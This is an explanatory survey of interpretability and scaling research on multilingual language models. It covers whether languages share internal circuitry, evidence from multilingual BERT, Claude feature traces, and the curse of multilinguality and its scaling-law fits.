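# Shared and Language-Specific Circuitry in Multilingual Language Models

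## What it would mean for languages to share circuitry

A multilingual language model is a single neural network trained on text in many languages, sometimes more than a hundred. Much of its work is the same across languages, such as interpreting words, making verbs agree with their subjects, and recalling that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Training, not the developers, determines which parts of the network do each job. It adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine how it computes) to improve the network's predictions of text. Training allows the network to use the same weights for the same job in French and Chinese but does not require it, so researchers have to examine the trained network to find out whether it does.

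Whether languages share circuitry matters to anyone who wants to check or change a model. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* that a method engineers develop for correcting a model in one language may carry over to others if the languages share circuitry, and may fail if they do not.

### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Given the input "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a good model continues with "Paris".

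The model first splits the sentence into tokens, the units of text it reads and writes. A common word is usually one token and a rarer word several. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan et al., 2026, *PatchLens*). The model then looks up each token in a table to get its vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer reads the token's vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. It contains hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

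A layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which move information between tokens. Each head assigns weights to the current token and all earlier ones, then copies transformed parts of their vectors to the current token in proportion to those weights. This is how information about "Eiffel Tower" can reach the word "of", where the model makes its prediction. The second part is a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately. It typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and each neuron responds to some pattern in the vector by adding something to it. After the last layer, an output step scores every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. To produce a longer reply, the model appends the chosen token to the text and runs again.

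"La tour Eiffel se trouve dans la ville de" passes through the same layers. Its tokens differ, so it starts from different vectors, but it should also end at "Paris". If the two sentences share any computation, it is probably in the middle layers, between those that assemble tokens into words and those that choose the output.

### Features, circuits and two kinds of test

A feature is a direction in a model's activations (the vectors it computes as it runs) that stands for something identifiable. Researchers prefer to study features rather than single neurons because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. To find features, they train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, that represents the activations using a few items from a very large dictionary. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used a related tool with 30 million features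 to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. One group of those features became active when the model was processing something related to Texas.

A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Lindsey and colleagues traced how a model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The "Dallas" features activate the "Texas" features, while the "capital" features activate a group that promotes naming some capital. The "Texas" features and this group then both activate features that promote the word "Austin". The model also uses a memorised shortcut from Dallas to Austin. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the term "circuit" to a 2020 research programme that described neural networks as features joined by understandable algorithms. Later work extended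 the term to connections between whole attention heads and feed-forward layers, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) recounts. "English and French share a circuit" can therefore mean that the same features are active in both languages or that the same heads matter in both, and a head that does several unrelated jobs can turn up in both for different reasons.

Ablation means switching a component off to see what the model can no longer do. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features that promote naming a capital made it give words that were not capitals. They pushed the features below zero, which is a stronger intervention than ablation, but the same reasoning applies.

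Activation patching copies an internal activation from one run of a model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda's *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) lists other names for it, including causal tracing and interchange intervention. The method takes three runs. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the first run uses a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, and the experimenter saves its activations. The second uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", which the model completes with "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces one activation with its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. When the replacement is the state at "Tower" from layer 20, the model predicts "Paris", so that one state is enough to change the answer. Patching tests whether a component's content is sufficient to produce a behavior, while ablation tests whether the model needs the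 component. A claim that two languages share something is much stronger with evidence from both.

### Three designs

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) contrasts two possibilities: a "French Claude" and a "Chinese Claude" running side by side, or a common core. With separate modules, the model would in effect be several models, one for each language. With a common core, an input stage for each language would convert words into language-neutral concepts, the core would work on those concepts, and an output stage for each language would put the result into words. A third possibility is that the model translates other languages into a pivot language, most likely English, and then translates the result back.

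| Design | Ablate a component | Patch a middle-layer state from an English run into a French run | Teach a fact in English only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate modules | Damage stays within one language | No sensible change, since the French parts use another format | The model cannot state it in French |
| Language-neutral core | Loss of a core part harms one ability in every language; loss of an input or output part harms one language | The content changes and the answer still comes out in French | The model can state it in French, so far as its French input and output stages work |
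| English as pivot | Loss of English parts harms every language; loss of French parts harms only French | The content changes, and the imported state is recognisably English | The model can state it in French, with errors typical of translation from English |

The separate-modules hypothesis predicts different results from the other two. A core and a pivot are harder to tell apart, because a pivot is in effect a core built from one language's representations. One test is to ablate components used only for English words. Under a strict pivot, this should impair a Spanish-to-French task even though no English appears in it. Another test uses distinctions that English lacks. Spanish *saber* and *conocer* correspond fairly well to French *savoir* and *connaître*, but English has "know" for both. A model that passed through English words would lose the distinction and have to guess which French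 verb to use.

The vocabulary is not settled either. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) uses "pivot" for a shared representation that forms even when no language dominates the training data, which the table calls a language-neutral core. A model could also combine designs, for example by recalling facts in a core and handling verb endings in separate parts.

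Learning a fact is the easiest of the three tests to run and the least conclusive. A model with a working shared core can fail in French because its French input stage does not recognise a name, while a model with separate modules can seem to pass if the answer is spelled the same in both languages, as "Paris" is.

### Multilingual BERT

The modern history begins with multilingual BERT, which nobody designed to connect languages. Google released BERT, a transformer that learned by filling in missing words, in 2018. The multilingual version had 12 layers and trained on the Wikipedias of 104 languages, with one vocabulary for all of them. It received no labels for the language of each text, and its objective did not reward giving similar vectors to a sentence and its translation.

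*How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* (Pires, Schlinger and Garrette, 2019) tested zero-shot cross-lingual transfer, in which a model is fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow task) in one language and tested in another. One task was to label each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. After fine-tuning on Urdu, which uses Arabic script, Multilingual BERT labelled 91% of Hindi words correctly, though none of the labelled words it was trained on were in Devanagari, the script of Hindi. Fine-tuning on Hindi itself gave 97%. After fine-tuning on English, the model scored 87% on Bulgarian but only 49% on Japanese.

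In the same year, *Beto, Bentz, Becas* (Wu and Dredze, 2019) tested the model on five tasks covering 39 languages, always fine-tuning on English. The model outperformed earlier methods built on cross-lingual word vectors on four of the five tasks. Its results varied a good deal by language. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing gives about 33%, it scored 82% in English, 74% in Spanish and 50% in Swahili.

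People were surprised because earlier systems had needed a bilingual dictionary, pairs of translated sentences, or at least a list of identical strings to align languages. Multilingual BERT had no such alignment step, and two years later *Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer* (2021) still described the mechanism as not fully understood.

These results rule out strictly separate modules, because if the network had processed Hindi and Urdu in different parts, training on labelled Urdu would not have helped it label Hindi. Two further findings by Pires and colleagues point towards a shared core with stages around it. First, they computed the average difference between the vectors of English and German sentences over 5,000 translated pairs, and added it to the vector of each English sentence. In all but the lowest layers, the nearest German sentence was then the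 right translation more than half the time, though accuracy dropped again in the last few layers. Second, they tested the model on text that mixed Hindi and English. It labelled 87% of the words correctly when the Hindi was in Devanagari but 50% when the Hindi was in Latin letters, so it could use what it had learned of Hindi grammar only through a spelling it had trained on. *First Align, then Predict* (2021) later described multilingual BERT in this way, as a lower part that aligns the languages and an upper, largely language-neutral part that does the task.

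Wu and Dredze found that a simple classifier could tell which of 99 languages a text was in with about 96% accuracy, from any layer they tried. This does not rule out shared circuitry, because a vector can carry a language-neutral concept in some of its dimensions and the identity of the language in others. Information can also be present in an activation without the model using it for the task at hand, a caution that Barez and colleagues attach to all work of this kind.

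### A natural experiment, and what confounds it

Multilingual training interests even people who don't study languages, because it gives a network many variants of one task. To predict French or Korean text, a model needs much the same knowledge of the world and much the same reasoning, but the symbols and some of the rules differ. The variants also differ by degrees. Danish and Norwegian are similar in nearly every way. Many languages change the verb to match its subject, English does so in the present tense only for "he", "she" or "it", and Chinese never does. *The Same but Different*, a case study of English and Chinese, examines the two main questions, which are whether models use the same circuitry where two languages apply the same grammatical process, and whether they use different circuitry where the processes differ.

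Nobody assigned the languages at random, though, and several things besides shared circuitry could produce the same results.

Shared tokens are the most obvious possible cause of shared representations. Digits, web addresses and words such as "DNA" appear in text of every language, and Pires and colleagues suspected that these tokens pull the words around them into a common space. Wu and Dredze found that transfer worked better the more tokens a language shared with the English training data, with correlations above 0.5 in four of their five tasks. Pires and colleagues found that transfer depended little on shared tokens when the task was to pick out names of people and places. An English-only BERT scored almost nothing on languages in other scripts, while the multilingual model still scored between 40% and 70% with almost no tokens in common. Their result seems the better guide to cause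 because the English-only model serves as a control. Languages that share many tokens with English also tend to resemble it in grammar, and Wu and Dredze's correlations can't separate the two effects.

Related grammars are therefore a separate confound. Hindi and Urdu are so close in everyday speech that many linguists treat them as one language with two scripts. The 91% transfer between them is good evidence that a model can do without shared spelling, but little evidence of what happens when the grammar changes. English and Japanese differ in script, word order and vocabulary, so the 49% cannot be attributed to any one of these differences. Pires and colleagues attribute it to word order. Their averages support this for languages that put the verb before the object, as English does. The model scored 82% when transferring between these languages and 67% when transferring from them to languages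 that put the verb last. From verb-last languages, however, it scored 64% to either group, so word order cannot be the whole explanation.

Training data can also contain translated text, because Wikipedia editors translate articles and the web has many bilingual pages and glossaries. Multilingual BERT's training objective included no translation signal, but its data may well have contained some, and larger corpora scraped from the web contain more.

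Unequal data is the last of these and matters most for the pivot design. Training corpora usually contain far more English than any other language, so circuitry that seems to favor English may only reflect those proportions. Unequal data also makes comparisons of performance harder to interpret, as does the curse of multilinguality, in which a model of fixed size does worse in each language when it has to learn more of them. The remedy is to train models on data chosen to control for these effects. *Tracing Multilingual Representations* trained models with different shares of English, and other researchers have used cloned languages, which are exact copies of a language with new identities for all the tokens, so only the symbols differ.

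### The link to learned optimization

Theorists of learned optimization expect the diversity of a task to affect what kind of algorithm training produces. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) offers a toy model in which training has P bits of "optimization power" to use on N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Training can use f(x) of those bits to build a general algorithm that does x bits of work itself whenever it runs, and divide the rest among the situations, so that each receives (P − f(x))/N + x bits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that P is 1,000 and that building an algorithm worth 10 bits takes 400. With 10 situations, specialised tuning alone gives each of them 100 bits, against 70 with the general algorithm. With 100 situations the figures are 10 and 16, so the general algorithm does better.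 A companion argument, based on compression, is that when tasks differ in detail but share their broad structure, one general procedure takes less room than many special ones, and training tends to favour compact solutions. Languages fit this second argument better, since the toy model assumes that the situations have nothing in common. Both arguments are theoretical, and multilingual models are among the few cases where researchers can count the procedures that a large network did learn.

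Languages can share components without sharing a single general procedure. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. It was active in plain sums, in tables of astronomical measurements, and in journal citations, where it helped to predict the year from the volume number. The circuits that decided when to add, and what, had to differ across these contexts. Similarly, one attention head might find the subject of the verb in both Spanish and Finnish, while separate neurons choose the endings in each language. A network could also hold two copies of one procedure, one per language, with no components in common. To establish that two languages use a single procedure, a researcher has to show that the same components do the same job at each step, and that activations from one language's run still work when inserted into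 the other's.

Hubinger and colleagues were mainly concerned with a further property, internal search. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A circuit that makes verbs agree in 20 languages may be general without comparing alternatives against any goal. Evidence that languages share circuitry can therefore support the claim that diverse tasks lead to general procedures, but it leaves open whether general procedures lead to search.

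## How languages compete for a model's capacity

When a model of fixed size is trained on more languages, its performance in each one drops. This loss, called the curse of multilinguality, seems to offer a way to measure how much languages share without looking inside the model. A new language would take a full share of the parameters from the others if each language used its own parts of the network, but it would need room for little more than its own words if languages shared nearly everything.

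### From 7 languages to 100

Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) named the curse of multilinguality in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, which introduced XLM-R, Facebook's model for 100 languages. Before building XLM-R, they trained smaller models with BERT's architecture on Wikipedia text in 7, 15, 30, 60 and 100 languages. Every set included English, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Swahili and Urdu. They scored the models on XNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another.

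Going from 7 to 15 languages helped, especially in languages with little text, such as Swahili and Urdu. Beyond 15, performance fell across all languages. Overall accuracy was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100.

Conneau and colleagues blamed dilution, since the same parameters had to serve more languages. Widening the residual stream from 768 to 960 dimensions brought the 30-language model level with the 7-language one, which supports this explanation, but widening it to 1,152 did not do the same for the 100-language model. They attributed the remaining gap to the vocabulary, because 100 languages had to share the 150,000 tokens that had served 7. In another test, they enlarged the vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens while keeping the total number of parameters constant. Accuracy rose by 2.8%, even though the rest of the network had to shrink. XLM-R has a vocabulary of 250,000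 tokens, whose vectors take up nearly half of its 550 million parameters.

The design cannot establish the cause, because adding languages reduced each language's share of the parameters, the vocabulary and the training batches at the same time.

### The penalty measured in text

Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, removed two of these confounds. They gave each model a target language and kept that language's text and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) the same while adding text in ten other languages. They trained 8,454 multilingual models, with up to 45 million parameters each, for 252 target languages.

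They expressed the results as amounts of text. For each language, they trained models on that language alone, using from 1 million up to 1 billion tokens where enough text was available, and fitted a curve of performance against the amount of training data. They used the curve to estimate how much text a single-language model of the same size would need to match a multilingual one.

In the largest models, adding a billion tokens of similar languages helped a language with 1 million tokens of its own as much as 22% more data in that language would have. It hurt a language with a billion tokens as much as removing 63% of its data, and in the smallest models as much as removing 88%. The most likely reason for the loss is a shortage of parameters, because larger models lost less and the language's own text and tokenizer hadn't changed. The gain for low-resource languages was largest, equivalent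 to 33% more data, when the researchers added only 100 million tokens.

Low-resource languages gained more when the added languages had similar grammar. Syntactic similarity accounted for 24% of the variation in performance, and adding geographic distance and vocabulary overlap raised this only to 26%. High-resource languages, by contrast, lost slightly more when the added languages were similar. That could happen if related languages use the same components but training on each language adjusts them in slightly different ways, though the experiment did not test this. All these models are tiny by current standards, so a billion tokens quickly uses up their capacity.

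### A formula for adding languages

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, worked at a larger scale, with 774 training runs and models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. They measured loss, the average error in predicting text, for which lower is better. For the curse they fitted this formula:

L = L∞ + A·K^φ / N^α + B·K^ψ / D^β

L is the loss in one language, K the number of languages, N the number of parameters, and D the number of training tokens in that one language. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because no model can predict text perfectly. The positive constants A and B set the size of the two terms, and the positive constants α and β set how fast the terms shrink as the model or its data grows. With one language, K^φ and K^ψ both equal 1, so the formula reduces to the standard scaling law.

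The exponents φ and ψ describe how the capacity and data terms change with the number of languages. The fitted φ is 0.11, so the capacity term grows as languages are added. The fitted ψ is −0.04, so the data term shrinks, because text in other languages partly substitutes for text in the target language. At 50 languages, the capacity term is about 54% larger than at one, and the data term is about 14% smaller.

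Suppose a developer wants to serve four times as many languages without raising the loss in any. The cheapest way is to hold each term constant:

- **Parameters.** K^φ grows by a factor of 4^φ, so N^α must grow by the same factor. N therefore grows by 4^(φ/α), which is 1.4.
- **Data per language.** K^ψ shrinks, so D can shrink too, by a factor of 4^(ψ/β), or about 0.68. Each language needs 32% less text.
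- **Total data.** Four times as many languages, each with 0.68 times the text, need 2.74 times as many tokens in all.

Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so serving four times as many languages takes about 3.8 times as much compute (1.4 × 2.74). The model itself is only 1.4 times as large.

The formula is based on 120 of the runs, with 4 to 50 languages, and it explained at least 87% of the variation in loss. Every language supplied the same number of tokens in these runs, whereas the amount of text on the web differs greatly between languages.

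### Which languages help each other

Longpre and colleagues also measured transfer and interference between pairs of languages, using models with 2 billion parameters. They recorded the loss that a single-language model reached after 42 billion tokens. They then counted how many tokens a model trained half on that language and half on another needed to reach the same loss. If the second language makes no difference, the bilingual model needs 84 billion tokens and scores 0. A model that needs only 63 billion scores 0.5, and one that needs 105 billion scores −0.5. They measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the others from related training signals.

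Language pairs with the same script averaged −0.23 and pairs with different scripts −0.39, so even languages that shared a script interfered on average. Sharing a language family also raised scores, but by less. Longpre and colleagues infer that transfer works mainly through shared tokens and spellings. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages.

One language often helped another without being helped in return. Across all pairs of languages, the score in one direction did not predict the score in the other (correlation −0.11), but closely related languages such as French and Spanish tended to help each other equally.

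Chang and colleagues found that grammar mattered more than vocabulary, but these results suggest the opposite. Chang and colleagues used very small models and scarce text, while this study used 2 billion parameters and plentiful text. Neither study fully separates the effects of grammar and vocabulary, and Wu and Dredze's correlations don't either.

### Four hundred languages with little loss

Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, report no significant curse of multilinguality in models with 1.1 and 3 billion parameters. In their main test, they trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, always including 40 billion in English, and raised the number of languages from 25 to 400. They ran one series with the other languages in their natural web-text proportions and another with flatter proportions,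 so that small languages appeared more often.

| Languages | English loss, natural proportions | English loss, flattened proportions |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 |
| 50 | 2.678 | 2.681 |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 |
| 200 | 2.680 | 2.696 |
| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 |

Loss in the other languages also stayed level when the training data kept its natural proportions, and rose by up to about 0.1 when the proportions were flattened. The rise was smaller when the researchers kept the amount of text in existing languages constant as they added new ones, so part of the original rise came from having less data per language.

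Much of the disagreement with the earlier work comes from how the training data was divided among languages. Foroutan and colleagues added languages in order of frequency and kept their natural proportions, so each new language brought less text than those already present. Going to 400 languages therefore changed the training data much less than one might expect. English also kept its 40 billion tokens throughout, whereas in the XLM-R experiments every language's share of training fell. Longpre and colleagues gave every language an equal share, which makes each added language as demanding as possible.

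The measures differ too. Foroutan and colleagues used a weighted average of the loss, and their comparison had no single-language model, so it cannot show any harm from the first 25 languages. A small change in loss can also correspond to a large change in the equivalent tokens that Chang and colleagues used. The worked example above implies that β is about 0.15, and at that value halving a language's text raises the data term by only 11%.

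Foroutan and colleagues conclude that the number of languages is not itself the problem. They blame limited capacity and, in the flattened mixtures, noisy text from very small languages. Their evidence supports the first explanation better than the second. Flattening the mixture adds noisy text, but it also trains the model substantially on more languages, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

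The results of one small experiment depended heavily on how it was set up. In *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure*, Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026) trained four-layer models on up to 100 languages in eight set-ups, varying whether total training grew with the number of languages, whether the languages had equal shares, and whether the tests covered all the languages or a fixed ten. Four set-ups showed a decline on every measure. The four that did not were generally those in which the tested languages kept a high number of tokens.

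### Too few parameters, or something else

Having less data per language explains some of the curse of multilinguality, but researchers still find it when they hold data per language constant. The cleanest test is in *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (Kesen, Kunz and colleagues, 2026). Its models read text as images, so they have no vocabulary to divide among languages. Each language supplied the same amount of training material whether the model learned 4, 8 or 16 languages. With 86 million parameters each, the 16-language model did worse than the 4-language model on all five benchmarks in the original four languages (English, Hindi, Chinese and Ukrainian). A 307-million-parameter model trained on the same 16 languages beat both on all five.

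That result makes a shortage of parameters the best-supported cause. Adding four languages in Latin script harmed the original four about as much as adding four in new scripts. If a common script helps mainly through shared tokens, as Longpre and colleagues suppose, the advantage should disappear in a model without tokens, as it did here. The test is weak, though, because English was the only original language in Latin script.

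The curse also appears in a much smaller model that reads text one character at a time. Rahbar (2026), in *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization*, trained a network of 1.49 million parameters to rewrite informal spellings, such as "tmrw" for "tomorrow", on 1 to 12 language datasets. A score of 1 meant perfect correction, and 0 meant no improvement over leaving the text unchanged. The average score over ten of the datasets peaked at 0.316 with two languages and fell to 0.191 with twelve, a drop of about 40%. With total training data held constant, the score fell by about 52%.

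Rahbar argues from the second figure that data volume is not the cause. But a constant total leaves each of twelve languages with much less text, so a shortage of data would also produce a steeper fall. The first figure is better evidence because each language kept all its text, but every run stopped after at most 8,000 steps, which left fewer steps per language when there were more languages. Spanish and Italian instead improved with more partners. Their datasets contained only about 550 and 920 words that needed correcting, and the model scored below zero on both throughout. Like Chang and colleagues' low-resource languages, they had more to gain than to lose from training alongside other languages.

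Since the curse appears in models that take pixels or characters as input, poor tokenization cannot be its only cause. It can still make the curse worse. Longpre and colleagues found that a model trained on one language needs more compute to reach a given loss if it has a multilingual vocabulary.

Trott and Rivière (2026), in *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation*, tested whether multilingual models handle ambiguous words worse than single-language models. "Lamb", for example, means an animal in "the friendly lamb" and food in "the marinated lamb". The researchers used human ratings of how closely such uses are related, in English and Spanish, and tested how well the distances between a model's vectors predicted them. Multilingual models did worse, even after the researchers controlled for model size.

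Three differences accompanied this penalty: multilingual models split words into more tokens, their vectors occupied a narrower range of directions, and, in Spanish, their attention heads attended less to the word that settles the meaning. Once the statistical model included all three measures, whether a language model was multilingual explained nothing further. The attention result is hard to interpret because more attention to the deciding word correlated with worse performance. The study is correlational and tested only older model families, such as BERT and RoBERTa.

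### Conflicting gradients

Languages can also interfere with each other during training. Each training step computes a gradient, the direction in weight space that raises the loss fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. A small step of size η for language i changes the loss in language j by approximately −η(g_i · g_j), where g_i and g_j are the gradients for the two languages. If the gradients point in broadly the same direction, their dot product is positive and the step lowers both losses, but if the dot product is negative, the step raises the loss in language j.

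Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov (2020), in *On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models*, looked for such conflicts in small bilingual models that paired English with one of six languages. Single-language models did better than the bilingual ones in every language but Swahili. Low-resource languages can suffer too. Telugu had only 300,000 sentences of training text, and its score for picking out names fell from 82.1 in the single-language model to 76.2 in the bilingual one. When the researchers cut the French and Russian training text to 100,000 sentences each, the bilingual models did better, apparently because single-language models overfit such small datasets.

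Early in training, English gradients conflicted with both Arabic and French gradients, more so with Arabic, while gradients from two batches of English were aligned. Wang and colleagues then pruned each bilingual model separately for its two languages to find which parameters each language needed. Many parameters mattered for both Arabic and English, but some mattered only for English. The important parameters overlapped more in attention layers than in feed-forward layers, and more in the lower half of the network than in the upper half.

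These correlations could arise even if conflict does no harm. Hoang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution*, reduced the conflicts directly. They fine-tuned models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on eight languages and adjusted the updates block by block. One of their methods subtracts from each language's gradient the part that points against another language's. Average scores were 0.8 to 1.8 points higher than with fine-tuning on balanced data in the eight languages, and 0.9 to 2.7 points higher in five languages that were not in the fine-tuning data. The gains in those five languages suggest that the adjustment has a more general effect than reducing conflicts among the eight.

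Conflicts were frequent in Llama-3-8B and much rarer in Qwen3-8B, a stronger multilingual model. They tended to concentrate in certain layers, often early or late ones, which is where a model with a language-neutral core would have its language-specific input and output stages.

Conflict does not reliably predict performance, however. *Data-Efficient Cross-Lingual Transfer with Language-Specific Subnetworks* (2022) compared two ways of training a fully shared model, and the method with better average results produced 13% more conflicts. Conflict and a shortage of parameters are also compatible explanations for competition between languages. In a crowded network, training cannot change the weights that French needs without disturbing those that Arabic needs, though it probably can when the network has spare capacity.

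### How much room languages need in principle

Bafna and colleagues proved that the residual stream, though fixed in width, need not be too narrow for a hundred languages. They set three conditions for a good multilingual space of vectors. Within each language, concepts must keep the same order of similarity as in a good single-language space. Each concept must lie closer to its translations than to any other concept in any language. No two vectors may be separated by less than a fixed minimum angle.

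The number of dimensions needed to meet these conditions grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages. The proof builds such a space. Each vector has two blocks: z, which encodes the concept and is the same in every language, and u, which marks the language and has length r. After scaling every vector to length 1, the similarity of concept c in language l to concept d in language m is

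(z_c · z_d + u_l · u_m) / (1 + r²)

Within one language, u_l · u_m is r², so only the concepts affect the order of similarity. Across languages, translations stay closest if the language markers lie within a narrow enough cone, because the differences between markers are too small to outweigh the differences between concepts. The number of markers that fit in the cone at a fixed separation grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the number of dimensions needed grows only logarithmically with the number of languages. Thirty extra dimensions are enough for 7,000 languages, roughly all those in the world. No arrangement can make this growth slower than logarithmic, because a concept's versions in different languages must stay apart.

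The constant offset that Pires and colleagues found between English and German sentences in multilingual BERT fits this structure.

The theorem assumes that every language has the same concepts, and it concerns where vectors lie, not how a network computes them. A model also needs weights to recognise each language's words and apply its grammar, and it could have too few weights for this even if its residual stream had ample room.

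### What loss curves cannot show

A model that performs worse as languages are added could have either shared or separate circuitry. Separate modules would hurt performance by dividing up the parameters. Full sharing could also hurt it, because the same weights would have to handle more kinds of input and output. A shortage of parameters may even lead a model to share more circuitry between languages.

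The fitted penalty is much smaller than it would be if languages shared no parameters. If a model divided its parameters equally among K separate modules, one per language, each language would have N/K parameters, the capacity term would become A·K^α/N^α, and φ would equal α. The worked example implies that α is about 0.45, four times the φ that Longpre and colleagues found. With separate modules, a model would need four times the parameters to cover four times the languages, whereas the fitted figure is 1.4 times.

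Models with different structures could produce the same factor of 1.4. A model with 87% of its parameters in a shared core and 13% in language-specific modules would grow to 1.4 times its size if the number of modules quadrupled. A model that shared every component might grow by the same factor if it had to widen all of them a little. The two would diverge as more languages were added. For the next fourfold increase in languages, the formula again gives 1.4, but the model with modules would have to more than double in size unless new languages could reuse the modules of related ones.

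Better performance does not always mean closer alignment between languages. As Kesen and colleagues added languages, the final layer's representations of sentences matched those of their translations less closely. Their larger model more than recovered the lost performance, and its middle layers aligned the languages better, but its final layer aligned them no better than the smaller model's did.

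Wang and colleagues' results show that models with similar scores within one language can differ greatly in how well they transfer what they learn to other languages. The researchers gave some bilingual models a separate set of feed-forward layers for each language, a more drastic separation than the small per-language modules called adapters. They also tested an existing, much larger 100-language model that shared all its layers. When they fine-tuned and tested the models in the same language, the average scores for picking out names were 86.5 with separate layers and 86.3 with shared ones. When they fine-tuned the models in English and tested them in the other languages, the scores were 13.8 with separate layers and 61.7 with shared ones.

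## Language-neutral concepts in the middle layers

Researchers study what languages share inside a model by tracing how it reaches the same answer in different languages. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt 'The opposite of "small" is' in English, French and Chinese, and the model completed each version with a word for "large" in the language of the prompt.

### The opposite of "small"

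The task combines an operation (finding an opposite), an operand ("small") and an output language. Lindsey and colleagues found a group of features for each.

On the word for "small", features in the early layers represent small size. At the last token of the prompt, features in the middle layers represent the idea of an opposite. Together they activate features that promote words for "large" in many languages. Other features in the first few layers detect the language of the text, such as some that are active on opening quotation marks in French. These language features activate others that select the French or Chinese word for "large".

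The model also does some language-specific processing to read the prompt. The French word *contraire* ("opposite") is split into several tokens, which the model has to combine before the language-neutral features become active.

To test this account, the researchers replaced one group of features at a time.

| Part replaced | Features suppressed | Features put in | New output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | "Opposite", at the last token | "Synonym", from an English prompt | A synonym of "small", in the language of the prompt |
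| Operand | Small size, on the word for "small" | Heat, from an English prompt about "hot" | The opposite of "hot", in the language of the prompt |
| Output language | Language detection, at the last token | Language detection for another language | "Large", in the new language |

The synonym and heat features came from English prompts but worked in French and Chinese. Each swap left the other two parts of the task intact. Swapping in the synonym features made the "large" features less active but did not change features earlier in the circuit, as the proposed order of steps predicts.

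The operation swap changed the output only when the researchers set the synonym features above about four times their activation in a real synonym prompt, and they used six times. The threshold is probably this high because the model has other pathways that produce "large", which the swap has to counteract. It was about the same in all three languages, which would be surprising if features taken from English worked less well in the French or Chinese circuit.

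The groups that Lindsey and colleagues labelled multilingual contained 27 features, 20 of which were active in all three prompts. When they pruned each graph of the computation to the features with the most influence on the output, only 10 of the 27 remained in all three graphs. The model therefore has much the same features available in each language but relies on them to different degrees.

The trace also leaves its most important step, the change from "small" to "large", partly unexplained. The "opposite" features seem to cause this change by altering which tokens the attention heads attend to. The method takes attention patterns as given, so it cannot show how this happens or whether the same heads do it in each language. Lindsey and colleagues add that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they published successful cases. The circuit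 is therefore good evidence that a model can work this way, but it doesn't show how often models do.

### Counting shared features

A broader test is to count the features that a text and its translation have in common. Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded every feature that became active anywhere in each version. For each layer and pair of languages they computed

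overlap = (features active in both texts) / (features active in either text)

In a hypothetical example, an English paragraph and its French translation each activate 300 features and share 150 of them. The overlap is 150 out of 450 distinct features, or one third. Some features are active in almost any text, so the researchers also measured the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages as a baseline. Only overlap above this baseline can reflect shared meaning.

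Features in the first and last layers were highly language-specific, while those in the middle layers were much more language-neutral. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, especially between Chinese and either English or French, which use a different script. Anthropic reported that the proportion of shared features was more than twice that of the smaller model.

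The evidence that larger models share more across languages comes from a comparison of only two models, and models of similar size can differ widely. Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, compared five models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters as they solved school maths problems in six languages. They trained sparse autoencoders that represent each activation with at most 128 features, then measured what proportion of the 128 was active in both languages of a pair. The proportion was 87–96% in Gemma-3-4B but 4–6% in Llama-3.2-3B. In two Qwen3 models, it rose with depth from 11–15% to 50–62%.

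The figures also depend on the autoencoder. Bogdanov and Huang trained a second set of autoencoders with an extra objective that encouraged similar features for the same problem in every language. In Phi-3-mini, the measured share rose from 1–17% to 9–39%, though the model had not changed. Comparisons of overlap between models therefore partly reflect differences between their autoencoders.

Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, revisited the results on Claude and noticed that overlap also increased with the length of the text. Longer texts may give more opportunity for stray activations unrelated to their meaning, which would undermine the measure. Alternatively, the model could be building a fuller and more language-neutral representation of the content as it processes more text.

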